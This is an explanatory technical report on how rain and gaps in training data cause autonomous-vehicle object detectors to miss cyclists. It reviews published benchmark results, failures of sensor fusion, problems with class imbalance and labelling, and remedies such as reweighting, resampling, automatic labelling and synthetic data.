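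*Robust Single Object Tracking in LiDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025) reports that a tracker called CXTrack scored 69 out of 100 for cars on clean lidar data and between 43 and 47 at five levels of simulated rain. Most of the loss came at the mildest level.

### Rain as a distribution shift

Rain can lower a detection score even when the sensor has recorded the cyclist fairly well. A network trained on dry streets has had few examples of rain capes or headlights reflected in the road, so it may respond weakly to a cyclist who is wearing a cape or surrounded by reflections. More varied training data can reduce this problem, known as distribution shift, but it can't restore points or pixels that the rain has removed. Most published scores combine the effects of distribution shift and missing sensor data.

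Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American driving dataset, and tested them without further training on 1,661 rainy images from ACDC, a Swiss one. Their main measure was average precision, which summarises the trade-off between precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds) over all confidence thresholds. A perfect score is 100. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered together.

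The detector with the best clear-weather results, YOLO11m, scored as follows:

| Object | Clear | Rain | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 83.1 | 78.4 | 6% |
| Truck | 63.4 | 49.9 | 21% |
| Person | 63.9 | 48.8 | 24% |
| Bus | 62.3 | 29.9 | 52% |

Precision for people fell only slightly, from 75% to 72%, but recall fell from 55% to 42%, so rain mostly caused the detector to miss people. The other four detectors lost between 21% and 27% of their average precision for people.

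Some of the loss could come from the change of country rather than the weather, but YOLO11m lost nothing on average in ACDC's fog images, which are also Swiss. The bus result is less reliable because the rainy images contain only 200 buses, and Swiss buses may not look much like American ones. The four classes did not include cyclists.

A planner could make some allowance for rain if a detection score of 0.6 still meant a 60% chance of being right. Mahin and colleagues checked this by grouping detections by score and comparing each group's average score with the share that was correct. For YOLO11m, the average mismatch was about two percentage points in both clear weather and rain. For DETR, a detector with a different architecture, it rose from 44 points in clear weather to 55 in rain. The calculation covers only the boxes a detector reports, so YOLO11m's small mismatch doesn't account for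 people it failed to detect.

#### Thresholds set in dry weather

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether an uncertainty threshold chosen in clear weather still works in rain. They ran four PointPillars networks on the nuScenes driving dataset and accepted a detection of a car only if the networks' combined uncertainty was below the threshold. In one test, they chose the threshold to keep wrong detections below 10% of those accepted. Wrong detections made up 9% of accepted detections in clear weather and 17% in rain.

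The uncertainty measure separated correct detections from wrong ones at least as well in rain as in clear weather, scoring 0.856 and 0.844 respectively on a standard test of separation. The problem was that wrong detections rose from 33% of the total in clear weather to 42% in rain and were spread differently over the frames. An engineer who checked only the separation score would have missed this.

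Patel and Jung don't treat the result as proof. Frames from one scene are nearly identical, so counting scenes is safer than counting frames. Their formula requires at least 29 independent scenes to choose the threshold and 36 more to test it before they can show that a detector meets a 10% limit. They had between nine and twelve rain scenes for each step. The rain and clear scenes also differed in location and traffic.

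A possible fix is to set a separate threshold for each kind of weather. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), this method kept a camera detector within a limit of 20% misses in every weather category of a test set, whereas a single threshold had exceeded the limit in fog. Across that test set and a set of night images, the method produced between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image. A tracker would remove some of them, but no car could drive usefully with 117 per image.

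### The February 2026 sensitivity study

A study from the US standards institute NIST, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), examined how rain combines with darkness, fog and partly hidden objects. The researchers simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 48 km/h in the driving simulator CARLA and fed its camera images to five detectors: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR.

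The first set of experiments varied cloud, rain, fog and two sun angles at three levels each and combined them with four degrees of obstruction, for a total of 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. The second set added 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather and additional obstacles, including trees and altered signs.

At each distance, the researchers recorded the probability that each detector gave to the stop sign, and set anything below 0.20 to zero. They measured confidence by the mean of the five values and disagreement by their standard deviation. A run passed if the mean reached 0.75 before the car came within its calculated stopping distance of the sign, 25.55 metres, and did not fall below that level afterwards. The unobstructed clear-weather run passed easily.

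The published rain cases all have something in front of the sign, so the comparison that matters is with a clear-weather run behind the same parked ambulance:

| Case | Rain setting | Other conditions | Mean at 25.55 m | Distance at which the mean reaches 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear control | 0% | Day, ambulance | About 0 | 13.5 m |
| Night rain | 67% | Night, ambulance | About 0 | 12.5 m |
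| Rain plus occlusion | 67% | Day, some cloud, ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Compound | 33% | Night, cloud, fog, ambulance | About 0 | 11–12 m |
| Extreme compound | 100% | Low sun, full cloud, heavy fog, tree | 0.70 | 19.5 m briefly, 8 m for good |

Even in clear weather, the ambulance delayed detection until far too late for the vehicle to stop in time. Rain added a delay of only one to two and a half metres, less than a fifth of a second at this speed. Vassilev and colleagues reasonably attribute the rain-plus-occlusion failure to the combined effect of the two, but their control suggests that the ambulance contributed much more than the rain. Across the first set, fog and a low sun affected the detectors more than rain did.

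Rain seems to have had a clearer effect on stability. In the night-rain case, the mean climbed to 0.68 at 16.5 metres, fell to 0.55 at 13.5 metres, and then rose past 0.75. A tracker with a threshold of 0.6 would have picked up the sign and then lost it as the car approached. In the extreme case, the mean crossed 0.75, dropped well below it, and fluctuated until the car was about eight metres away.

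The pass mark is also lenient for the rain runs because it is based on dry asphalt. For the study's example of a slippery wet road, the same formula gives a stopping distance of about 51 metres instead of 26.

These simulated results don't convert directly to a robotaxi in heavy rain. CARLA's rain setting is a percentage with no equivalent in mm/h, its weather effects are simplified, and its camera images have no motion blur. The detectors were trained on general photographs, not driving data, and the car had no lidar or radar input. The researchers also made two drives in a real car, with a person partly blocking the sign. At 16 km/h, the mean fell from 0.85 to 0.15 about ten metres from the sign, then recovered. At 40 km/h, it was still near zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres, and the disagreement was also near zero because all five detectors missed the sign. The researchers mention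 no rain in either drive, so the drives support the findings on unstable and late detection but not those on rain.

### Combining sensors when one is degraded

A robotaxi with lidar and radar collects more information than one with only cameras, but the benefit depends on the stage at which its software combines the sensor data.

In early fusion, the software merges raw sensor measurements, for example by giving each lidar point the colour of the matching camera pixel. If a raindrop on the lens smears the image, the points on a cyclist can take on the colour of a van beside her, and the detector has no separate, undisturbed version of the scene.

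In feature-level fusion, a separate network for each sensor first converts its data into features, numbers that describe each patch of the scene. The software places these features on a shared overhead map of the road and runs one detector on the result. A blurred image still produces features with ordinary-looking values. The detector combines them with the lidar features in the proportions it learned from clean data, so bad features can cancel good ones. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) attributes the fragility of both early and feature-level designs to this close coupling of sensor data. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) reports that in benchmark tests, standard designs are consistently unable to locate objects once the lidar signal fails.

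Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor and combines the resulting lists of objects. A degraded camera image can't corrupt the lidar's calculations, but the rule for combining the lists can still miss a cyclist. Suppose the lidar detector gives her a confidence score of 0.7 and the camera detector gives her 0.2. The average is 0.45, which falls below a threshold of 0.5, although the lidar alone would have detected her. Taking the higher score avoids this miss but keeps every false alarm from either sensor. Late fusion also discards weak evidence before combining it, such as a few lidar points and a faint camera outline that would have been enough to detect her only if considered together.

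Detection software often handles a missing sensor more easily than a degraded one. *MambaFusion* (2026) randomly removed a sensor during training so that the network learned to work without it. The network kept 85% of its average precision without a camera and 67% without lidar. In rain, a blurred image arrives on time and in the right format, so the software gets no signal to switch to the behaviour it learned for a missing camera. This is why, as *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) notes, a fused detector can do worse than a single sensor that works properly.

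#### Scores in real rain

*DinoRADE* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026) reports average precision for cars on K-Radar, a dataset with 35,000 frames recorded in real weather. The results include the paper's own radar-camera detector and the radar-only detector from *RADE-Net* (2026). The scores are lower than those for camera images partly because each box must match in three dimensions.

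| Detector | Sensors | Normal | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel-RCNN | Lidar | 81.8 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| TED-S | Lidar | 74.3 | 53.6 | 45.7 |
| TED-M | Lidar and camera | 77.2 | 54.3 | 47.4 |
| MixedFusion | Lidar and camera | 84.5 | 55.3 | 53.3 |
| *RADE-Net* | Radar | 66.3 | 57.2 | 82.1 |
| DinoRADE | Radar and camera | 72.8 | 68.4 | 69.7 |

Comparing detectors within one kind of weather is safer than comparing one detector across kinds of weather, because the roads, traffic and distances also differ. These differences explain why radar scored higher in fog than in normal weather.

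TED-M, which adds a camera to TED-S, scored 2.9 points higher than TED-S in normal weather but only 0.7 points higher in rain. DinoRADE, which combines radar with a camera, scored 11 points higher than radar alone in rain but 12 points lower in fog, and it also scored lower in sleet and heavy snow. The designs differ in more than the camera, so the camera may not explain all of the lower scores. It is still a likely cause, since Leitgeb and colleagues estimate that weather partly or completely obscured the camera image in about 17,000 frames, nearly half of the dataset.

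The scores for other road users are much less useful. With a newer set of labels, DinoRADE scored 71 for cars in rain and zero for pedestrians, but the rainy training frames contained almost no pedestrians. The rainy test frames contained no bicycles. A high overall score on K-Radar is therefore no evidence that a detector can find a cyclist in the rain.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Adjustable fusion weights

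If a fixed mixture of sensors fails in rain, the software can adjust the mixture. DinoRADE calculates a weight Γ between 0 and 1 for the features in each cell of its road map:

fused features = Γ × radar features + (1 − Γ) × camera-refined features

At Γ = 1 the camera has no influence. Adding the camera with this gate raised the score for cars over all weather from 61.7 to 69.6, and estimating height from the radar data raised it further to 71.4. The fog result suggests that the network doesn't always learn to reduce the camera's influence enough. The complete detector, which was not optimised for speed, took 190 milliseconds per frame. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.6 metres in that time.

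Giving each sensor a single weight for the whole scene would be too crude. *SARFusion* (2026) notes that weather often affects everything in view, while distance or a local fault may affect just one object. A drop on the lens, for example, might cover only a cyclist. *RAF* (2026), which weights camera, lidar and radar by reliability, criticises earlier three-sensor methods for ignoring obstructions that vary across the image. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports leading results for a module that handles a damaged or missing sensor, but its benchmark, MultiCorrupt, uses simulated damage.

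#### 4D radar

A 4D radar measures height as well as distance, direction and closing speed. On K-Radar's rain data, the radar-only detector scored higher for cars than every lidar and lidar-camera detector in the comparison. Across all weather, with the newer labels, it scored 5.4 for pedestrians and 1.5 for bicycles, compared with 33.0 and 21.9 for DinoRADE, probably because of radar's poor resolution. On this evidence, 4D radar is a good backup for detecting cars in rain but very poor at detecting cyclists.

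#### Cleaning the data before detection

Software can try to delete raindrop echoes from a lidar scan before the detector runs, but it may also delete some of the few points left on a cyclist. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) provides lidar and 4D radar data from artificial rain, with each point labeled as rain, pedestrian, biker or another class. Researchers can use it to count how many of a cyclist's points a filter removes, which is more informative than the share of raindrops it catches. Filtering also doesn't restore missing points, and *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) concludes that lidar remedies often help little once rain or snow has badly degraded the scene's shape in the data.

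Image restoration uses a neural network to reconstruct a clean picture from a rainy one. It can sharpen a blurred outline, but where a drop has removed the detail, the network fills in something plausible, which may be an empty road. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) restores both images and lidar scans. Its main score averages results over five severity levels of artificial weather, so a good result in drizzle could hide a poor one in a downpour. Blowing the water off the lens recovers real information, but in the air-jet test the detector still failed in more than half the attempts.

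#### Training with artificial rain

Engineers can add artificial rain to dry training data, a technique known as augmentation. They can reuse the existing labels because cyclists and other objects stay in the same place. The crudest versions draw streaks over an image. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a paper on drone detection, shows that these streaks do not account for the distance to objects and that the scene keeps its direct sunlight and sharp shadows. A network trained on such images may learn to ignore streaks without learning anything about wet roads or dark skies.

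Newer generators also change the lighting and the road surface. *GSRAIN* (2026) does this for three-dimensional street scenes, but it can control rain intensity only up to 13 mm/h, below the 16 mm/h that the CARISSMA researchers treated as heavy rain. With the generator in *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026), a detector's overall score at the heaviest settings was close to its score on ACDC's images of real rain. The similar scores are encouraging, but the detector may have missed different objects in each set of images.

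### From synthetic rain to real rain

Older benchmarks such as nuScenes-C, KITTI-C and Robo3D added simulated damage to clean recordings. They made it easy to compare detectors under identical conditions, but a detector can score higher on them by adapting to the simulator. LISA's simulated rain does not match Waymo's real rain, which is a reason to be cautious about results from simulated rain. Xia and colleagues argue that simulated rain used in tests should be realistic and should also affect perception software as natural rain does.

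Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) built *S2R-Bench* to compare how perception software performs in simulated and real conditions. They recorded real sensor problems around Beijing and used established tools to simulate matching ones, producing 10,117 labelled frames in total. They say existing simulations leave out effects such as frozen sensors and cars covered in snow. They found noticeable differences between their simulated and real recordings, but still conclude that simulation is useful. Cyclists make up about 19% of the labelled objects, far more than in most datasets. The bad weather in the benchmark is snow and fog, which limits its relevance to rain.

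*Understanding and Repairing Cooperative Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) reports a small test on natural rain. The researchers took a detector that combines lidar scans from two viewpoints, retrained it on dry scans from which they had removed some points outside the objects, and tested it on one rain-affected and one dry recording. Its average precision for vehicles improved on both, but at an unchanged confidence threshold it also produced 53 more false detections in the 168 rainy pairs of scans and 36 more in the 207 dry pairs.

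The gain varied across training runs. When the researchers raised a weight in their method from zero to its full value, the rain score changed by between −1.1 and +2.0 points, and the dry score fell in every run, by up to 6.4 points. The rainy recording lasts only 17 seconds and contains 29 vehicles, so even the direction of the effect in real rain is uncertain.

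## How gaps in training data lead to missed cyclists

A detector can miss a cyclist even on a dry day with good sensor data if the cyclist looks unlike those in its training examples. The data may contain too few cyclists, or many who look alike. The labels may also not reliably distinguish cyclists from pedestrians or parked bicycles. If the test set has only a handful of cyclists, the weakness can go unnoticed until the car is in service.

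### Too few cyclists

Most published detectors learn from a small number of public datasets. KITTI, from 2012, covers the German city of Karlsruhe and its surroundings, and *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) calls it by far the most widely used in the field. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, released 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, recorded mainly in San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. Cars far outnumber bicycles in all three:

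| Dataset | Vehicle boxes | Cyclist or bicycle boxes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 28,741 cars | 1,627 cyclists | 18 to 1 |
| nuScenes (training part) | 413,318 cars | 9,478 bicycles | 44 to 1 |
| Waymo Open | 6.1 million vehicles | 67,000 cyclists | 91 to 1 |

The KITTI counts come from *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023), and the nuScenes counts come from *Class-balanced Grouping and Sampling for Point Cloud 3D Object Detection* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019).

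A detector learns from fewer cyclists than these numbers suggest, because the same person gets a new box in every labelled frame. The 67,000 cyclist boxes in Waymo's dataset belong to only 620 tracks, with an average of 108 boxes, or about 11 seconds, per track. The dataset has about 60,000 vehicle tracks.

### How the training loss favours cars

Training tries to reduce a single number, the loss, which adds up the detector's errors over all the examples. A common loss for an object's type is:

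loss = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the detector gives to the correct type. Suppose a batch of scenes contains 436 cars and 10 bicycles, which is the nuScenes ratio, and p is 0.9 for each car and 0.3 for each bicycle. The cars then contribute about 46 to the loss and the bicycles about 12, even though the detector already classifies cars well and bicycles badly.

Raising the network's confidence in every car from 0.90 to 0.92 would reduce the loss by 9.6. Raising its confidence in every bicycle from 0.3 to 0.6, enough to pass a confidence threshold of 0.5, would reduce the loss by only 6.9. If the network can't do both, training favours the small improvement on cars. Zhu and colleagues describe the same effect in the nuScenes dataset, where common classes dominate the parts of the network that all classes share.

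A detector also has to classify locations that contain no object, and these far outnumber even the cars. "Background" is usually the safest prediction for an unfamiliar shape, so the detector is likely to miss a rare kind of cyclist entirely rather than label it as the wrong type of object.

### Averages that hide a weak class

Researchers usually rank detectors by mean average precision, the average of the scores for all classes. Caesar and colleagues tested two detectors on nuScenes whose means were almost identical:

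| Detector | Sensor | Car | Pedestrian | Bicycle | Mean of ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Lidar | 68.4 | 59.7 | 1.1 | 30.5 |
| MonoDIS | Camera | 47.8 | 37.0 | 24.5 | 30.4 |

PointPillars found almost no bicycles, but bicycles are one of ten classes, so they count for only a tenth of the mean score. Pooling all objects into one score would make this weakness even harder to see. Bicycles make up about 1% of the nuScenes training boxes, so a detector that found 90% of all other objects and no bicycles would still find 89% of objects overall.

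PointPillars' bicycle score of 1.1 also overstates the danger to people riding on the road. The score rose to 30 when Caesar and colleagues counted only objects on roads and pavements. They think the bicycles elsewhere were mostly parked and partly hidden.

#### More recent scores

Detectors do much better on cyclists in Waymo's data. *STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a Waymo study, lists results for several earlier detectors. On the easier of the benchmark's two difficulty levels, PointPillars scored 72.1 for vehicles and 64.4 for cyclists, while CenterPoint, from 2021, scored 76.4 and 76.8.

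This doesn't fit well with the idea that the ratio of cars to cyclists determines the result, since Waymo's ratio is the most lopsided of the three. The absolute number of examples probably matters more, and Waymo has about seven times as many cyclist boxes as nuScenes has bicycle boxes. Waymo's lidars also produce around 177,000 points per frame, compared with 34,000 for nuScenes, which helps in detecting thin objects like bicycles. The scores for different classes aren't strictly comparable, because Sun and colleagues required a predicted box to overlap the true one by 70% for vehicles but only 50% for pedestrians.

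On nuScenes, bicycles remain difficult. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately over 187,544 labelled objects and recorded which of them found each one:

| Found by | Bicycles | Pedestrians | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither detector | 46.0% | 37.1% | 23.0% |
| Lidar only | 18.5% | 20.8% | 19.6% |
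| Camera only | 14.2% | 13.7% | 5.3% |
| Both detectors | 21.3% | 28.4% | 52.1% |

These results don't show that a robotaxi misses nearly half of all cyclists, because the bicycles include parked ones and some of the objects were more than 50 metres away, where 58% of objects of any kind were missed by both detectors. A detector that fuses data from the two sensors could also combine evidence that is too weak for either sensor alone.

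The matching rule also penalizes the same sideways error more for bicycles than for cars. Cao and colleagues counted a detection only if the predicted and true boxes, seen from above, overlapped by more than 30% of their combined area. If the predicted box for a bicycle 60 centimetres wide is 35 centimetres too far to one side, the overlap is 26% and the detection counts as a miss. The same error on a car 1.9 metres wide leaves an overlap of 69%.

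Still, the two detectors tended to miss the same bicycles. The camera missed 64.5% of all bicycles and the lidar missed 60.2%. If the misses were independent, both detectors would have missed about 39% of the bicycles, but both missed 46%. Distance probably explains part of this overlap, because a faraway bicycle is hard for either sensor to detect. Even so, the overlap means that a second sensor adds less protection than its own score implies.

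### Too little variety

A dataset can include thousands of cyclists and still have none who look like the one a robotaxi encounters. A cargo bike with a box in front has a different outline from a racing bike. A rain cape hides the rider's arms and much of the frame. Someone pushing a bicycle walks like a pedestrian but has a bicycle's wheels beside them. The woman killed by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was pushing a bicycle. Even an ordinary bicycle's outline changes with the viewing angle, from nearly two metres long from the side to about 60 centimetres wide from behind.

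Sun and colleagues measured how well detectors trained in one place work in another, though only for vehicles and pedestrians. They trained one set of detectors on scenes from San Francisco and another on more suburban scenes from Phoenix and Mountain View, then tested both in San Francisco. The scores below are average precision, lowered when a detector gets an object's heading wrong.

| Trained on | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
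|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 49.2 | 47.6 |
| Suburban scenes | 42.5 | 29.7 |
| Both | 50.3 | 46.0 |

The suburban training data had 1.9 million vehicle boxes but only 210,000 pedestrian boxes, about a tenth of San Francisco's. The pedestrian score therefore suffered from both fewer examples and a change of surroundings, and it fell much further than the vehicle score. Adding the suburban data to San Francisco's did not improve pedestrian detection there. Cyclists are about 40 times rarer than pedestrians in the same dataset, so a similar test for them would have had very few examples.

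Researchers sometimes remove rare cases from their datasets. For *BikeActions*, Buettner, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) collected 852 examples of what pedestrians and cyclists do in traffic, such as standing, cycling or signalling a turn. They dropped waiting cyclists because they had too few examples. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a robotaxi will regularly encounter cyclists waiting at red lights.

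#### Rare combinations

Rare conditions become much rarer when they have to occur together. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of frames have heavy rain and 2% have a cyclist. If the two are independent, a million frames contain:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 200 frames with both

People tend to cycle less in heavy rain. If a frame with heavy rain is half as likely as other frames to include a cyclist, the number of heavy-rain frames with cyclists falls to about 100. If one cyclist in 50 rides a cargo bike, about two of those frames include a cargo bike.

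Even the 200 frames may show very few people. At ten frames per second, a cyclist who stays in view for ten seconds appears in 100 frames, so two cyclists could account for all 200. The frames would show each cyclist from slightly different angles, but in the same clothes and the same rain.

The labels in nuScenes suggest that it has many more frames of bicycles in rain. About 19% of its labelled frames are rainy and 22% of its training frames contain a bicycle, so roughly 1,200 frames would have both if rain and bicycles were independent. The number showing someone cycling through heavy rain is certainly smaller, because Caesar and colleagues label a scene as rainy if there are drops on the windscreen, even if the rain has stopped, and Zhu and colleagues note that most of the bicycles have no rider. How much smaller can't be worked out from these labels.

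### Labels that disagree about what a cyclist is

Datasets label cyclists and bicycles differently. KITTI has a class for cyclists but none for bicycles without riders. nuScenes has a bicycle class that includes parked bicycles, and a separate attribute records whether there is a rider. Cityscapes, a dataset of street images, has one class for bicycles and another for riders. *Semantic Information for Object Detection* (2023) explains that a "rider" may be on a bicycle or a motorcycle. *Deep Multi-modal Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a dataset with separate labels for distinguishable individuals ("person"), indistinguishable ones ("people") and cyclists.

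Such differences can turn a confident detection into a miss. Suppose a detector trained on mixed labels encounters someone pushing a bicycle. It gives a probability of 0.45 to "pedestrian", 0.45 to "cyclist" and 0.10 to "background". The combined probability that someone is there is 0.90, but neither type reaches a threshold of 0.5, so software that checks each type separately discards both.

Merged labels cause a different problem by hiding missed cyclists in the results. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* combines pedestrians, seated people and cyclists in its count of about 6,336 people in KITTI. About a quarter are cyclists, so a detector that missed every cyclist but found everyone else would still find 74% of the people.

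A merged label can also cause errors in path prediction, even after the cyclist is detected. In nuScenes, moving pedestrians average 1.3 metres per second and moving bicycles average 4. If the predictor used a typical walking speed for everyone labelled "person", it would predict that a cyclist would travel about four metres in three seconds instead of 12. A tracker that measures the cyclist's speed should correct most of this error, but it needs a few detections first.

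Caesar and colleagues labelled 23 classes of object, but their benchmark scores only ten, after merging similar classes and removing those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Wheelchairs, personal mobility devices and bicycle racks are among the classes left out, so missing them doesn't lower a detector's score. For the PointPillars test, the researchers also deleted all lidar points inside bicycle racks before training. A robotaxi using such a detector would encounter full bicycle racks on the road without having been trained on any.

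Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 78 datasets in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* and found that uneven class distributions and inconsistent or insufficient labels were recurring limitations.

### Test sets too small to reveal the weakness

Engineers usually take test data from the same recordings as training data, so whatever is rare in one is rare in the other. If a detector finds all n cyclists in a test, and they are independent of each other, its true miss rate could still be as high as:

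1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95% confidence. With 20 cyclists, the limit is 14%. Showing that the detector misses fewer than 1% takes about 300 cyclists without a single miss, and the same number again for each condition, such as heavy rain or darkness, that engineers want to check separately.

Waymo's validation set has 202 of the dataset's 1,150 scenes. If cyclists were spread evenly over the scenes, it would have about 110 of the 620 cyclist tracks, only about 12 of them at night. K-Radar's rainy test frames contain no bicycles.

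The scoring rules can also remove the hardest cyclists from a test. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes the nuScenes rules, which count bicycles only within 40 metres and exclude any object with no lidar or radar return. Sun and colleagues likewise ignore objects without lidar points in their 3D test. This is a fair way to test a detector, which can't find what the sensors didn't record. But if rain removed every return from a cyclist, the benchmark would leave her out instead of counting a miss, so scores under these rules can underestimate how often the whole car misses people.

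### Car-trained detectors on a bicycle

*Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (Finkbeiner, Buettner et al., 2026), a study from Munich, tests four lidar detectors on recordings from an electric bicycle with two lidars and a camera on the front. The detectors had already been trained on nuScenes, a dataset recorded from cars. The study tests them first unchanged and then after further training on other recordings from the same bicycle.

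The extra training data consisted of 941 frames from 33 scenes. A group of detectors trained on several car datasets labelled these frames automatically, and a tracker linked the boxes over time to make them more consistent. The labels contained 9,903 vehicles, 4,311 pedestrians and 2,131 cyclists. The test set had 86 frames from three other scenes, with 365 cyclists among 1,854 boxes that a person had checked.

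| Detector | Vehicles, before → after | Pedestrians, before → after | Cyclists, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 68.5 → 81.3 | 27.9 → 59.7 | 48.9 → 74.4 |
| SECOND-MH | 78.6 → 80.7 | 44.1 → 68.3 | 47.0 → 73.5 |
| TransFusion-L | 78.8 → 83.8 | 49.7 → 69.8 | 58.4 → 77.7 |
| VoxelNeXt | 79.3 → 83.5 | 51.8 → 70.5 | 59.5 → 77.7 |

Before retraining, all four detectors scored at least 19 points lower for cyclists than for vehicles. Retraining narrowed the gap to between about six and seven points. It also reduced misses in every class for all four detectors. Where a detector had reported too many pedestrians or cyclists, retraining removed most of those false alarms. Many of the false pedestrians were poles and plants, which look more like standing people in data from a lidar mounted low on a bicycle.

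Finkbeiner and colleagues blame the weak initial scores partly on the shortage of cyclists and pedestrians in car datasets. That is plausible, but their experiment can't separate this shortage from other differences between the datasets. The bicycle's lidars sit lower than a car's and travel among other cyclists. It has two 128-beam lidars, while nuScenes uses one with 32 beams, and its data comes from Munich rather than Boston and Singapore. The target class also changes, from bicycles that mostly have no rider to cyclists. Retraining adapts the detector to all of these differences at once. To separate the causes, researchers would need to drive a car with the same lidars along the same streets and compare the scores.

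The test is also small. Its 365 boxes could represent as few as 13 people, because each scene lasts 15 seconds and one cyclist can appear in every labelled frame of a scene. The person checking the test labels started from the automatic ones, which may have made it easier to overlook cyclists the automatic system had missed. The study mentions no rain, and Buettner and colleagues, who built the bicycle, made their own recordings with it only by day in dry weather.

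The recovery took only about 2,100 imperfect cyclist labels from the right setting, which raised the cyclist scores by 18 to 27 points. This suggests that a robotaxi maker entering a new city or changing its sensors should collect and label some local data before relying on its old scores.

### Remedies

#### Mining fleet logs

A robotaxi fleet records far more than people can label, so engineers search its logs for rare cases. Caesar and colleagues chose 1,000 interesting scenes by hand from 15 hours of driving for the nuScenes dataset, taking care to include rare classes and dangerous situations. Bicycles still made up about 1% of the bounding boxes.

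An automatic search can look for frames where the sensors disagree. If the lidar detector reports a cyclist and the camera detector does not, at least one of them is wrong, and the frame is worth checking. In the results from Cao and colleagues, 33% of the bicycles were found by only one detector, so this search could turn up many useful examples. However, it would not turn up the 46% that both detectors missed, which are the most dangerous.

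Cao and colleagues also searched their labelled results for combinations of conditions that predict a miss. For example, both detectors missed 82% of pedestrians who were far away and had few lidar points, compared with 31% of all objects. Engineers can use such combinations to decide what data to collect next, but only for conditions that someone has already labelled.

Engineers can also search for tracks that begin unusually close to the car, then label the cyclist in the earlier frames. A cyclist whom the car first detects at 15 metres was probably visible at 40. This search won't find a cyclist whom the software never detected, unless something else, such as a record of hard braking or a rider's complaint, points to the moment.

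#### Reweighting and resampling

Engineers can change the loss so that difficult examples count for more. Focal loss, which Zhu and colleagues used, multiplies the ordinary loss by a factor that shrinks as the detector becomes more confident:

focal loss = −(1 − p)² · ln(p)

In the earlier example with 436 cars and 10 bicycles, focal loss raises the bicycles' share of the loss from about a fifth to 93%. But it also amplifies labelling mistakes, because the detector's predictions keep differing from a wrong label, which makes the mislabelled object look difficult.

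Zhu and colleagues also showed the network scenes with rare classes more often. They expanded the nuScenes training set from 28,130 scans to 128,100 by repeating scans, which raised the number of bicycle boxes from 9,478 to 58,276. But scans with bicycles usually also contain many cars, so the number of car boxes rose to almost two million. The ratio of car boxes to bicycle boxes fell only from 44:1 to 34:1.

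Pasting single objects into scans avoids this. The researchers cut labelled objects out of their scans and inserted six bicycles and two cars into each training scan. Their complete detector scored 22.3 for bicycles and 81.1 for cars. In the same table, PointPillars scored 1.6 for bicycles, but the researchers' detector also had a better network, so the extra bicycles don't explain the whole gain.

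None of this adds new kinds of cyclist to the training data. The network trains on the same few thousand examples repeatedly, and it may learn to recognise those bicycles instead of bicycles in general. The method also excluded objects with fewer than five lidar points from pasting, which can exclude cyclists who return few points because of heavy rain.

#### Automatic labelling

An automatic labeller can be more accurate than the detector in a car because it doesn't have to run in real time. Waymo's version, as Li and colleagues describe it, runs after the drive and uses frames from before and after the one it is labelling. If a cyclist becomes clear at 15 metres, the labeller can use those later frames to place her bounding box in the earlier frames, when she was 40 metres away.

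The labeller may miss the same objects as the detectors it trains. Waymo trained its labeller on scenes labelled by people, and in the first stage of training the detector learned only from automatic labels with a confidence of at least 0.3. If the labeller doesn't recognise a cyclist in a cape, the detector can't learn from her as a positive example in that stage. A later stage used 600,000 scenes with human labels, which should correct some of these errors if the scenes include such cyclists.

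Finkbeiner and colleagues' automatic labels scored only 60.2 for cyclists against human-checked labels, mostly because they missed people. Encouragingly, all four detectors trained on the automatic labels still scored above 73. A detector can learn the general pattern from incomplete labels if the omissions are fairly random, but it has no pattern to learn for a type of cyclist that the labels always omit.

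#### Generated scenes

Engineers can include as many cyclists as they want in generated images. *LTDA-Drive* (2025) uses a generative model to replace cars in KITTI images with pedestrians and cyclists. This raised the number of labelled cyclists from 734 to about 1,500, and their share of all labelled objects from 4.24% to 7.56%.

An image generator trained on few images of cargo bikes may draw them badly or always draw the same one. An inserted cyclist may also have the wrong shadow or stand out unnaturally from the background, and a detector can learn to find these editing marks instead of the cyclist. For a car with several sensors, the generated camera, lidar and radar data would also have to agree.

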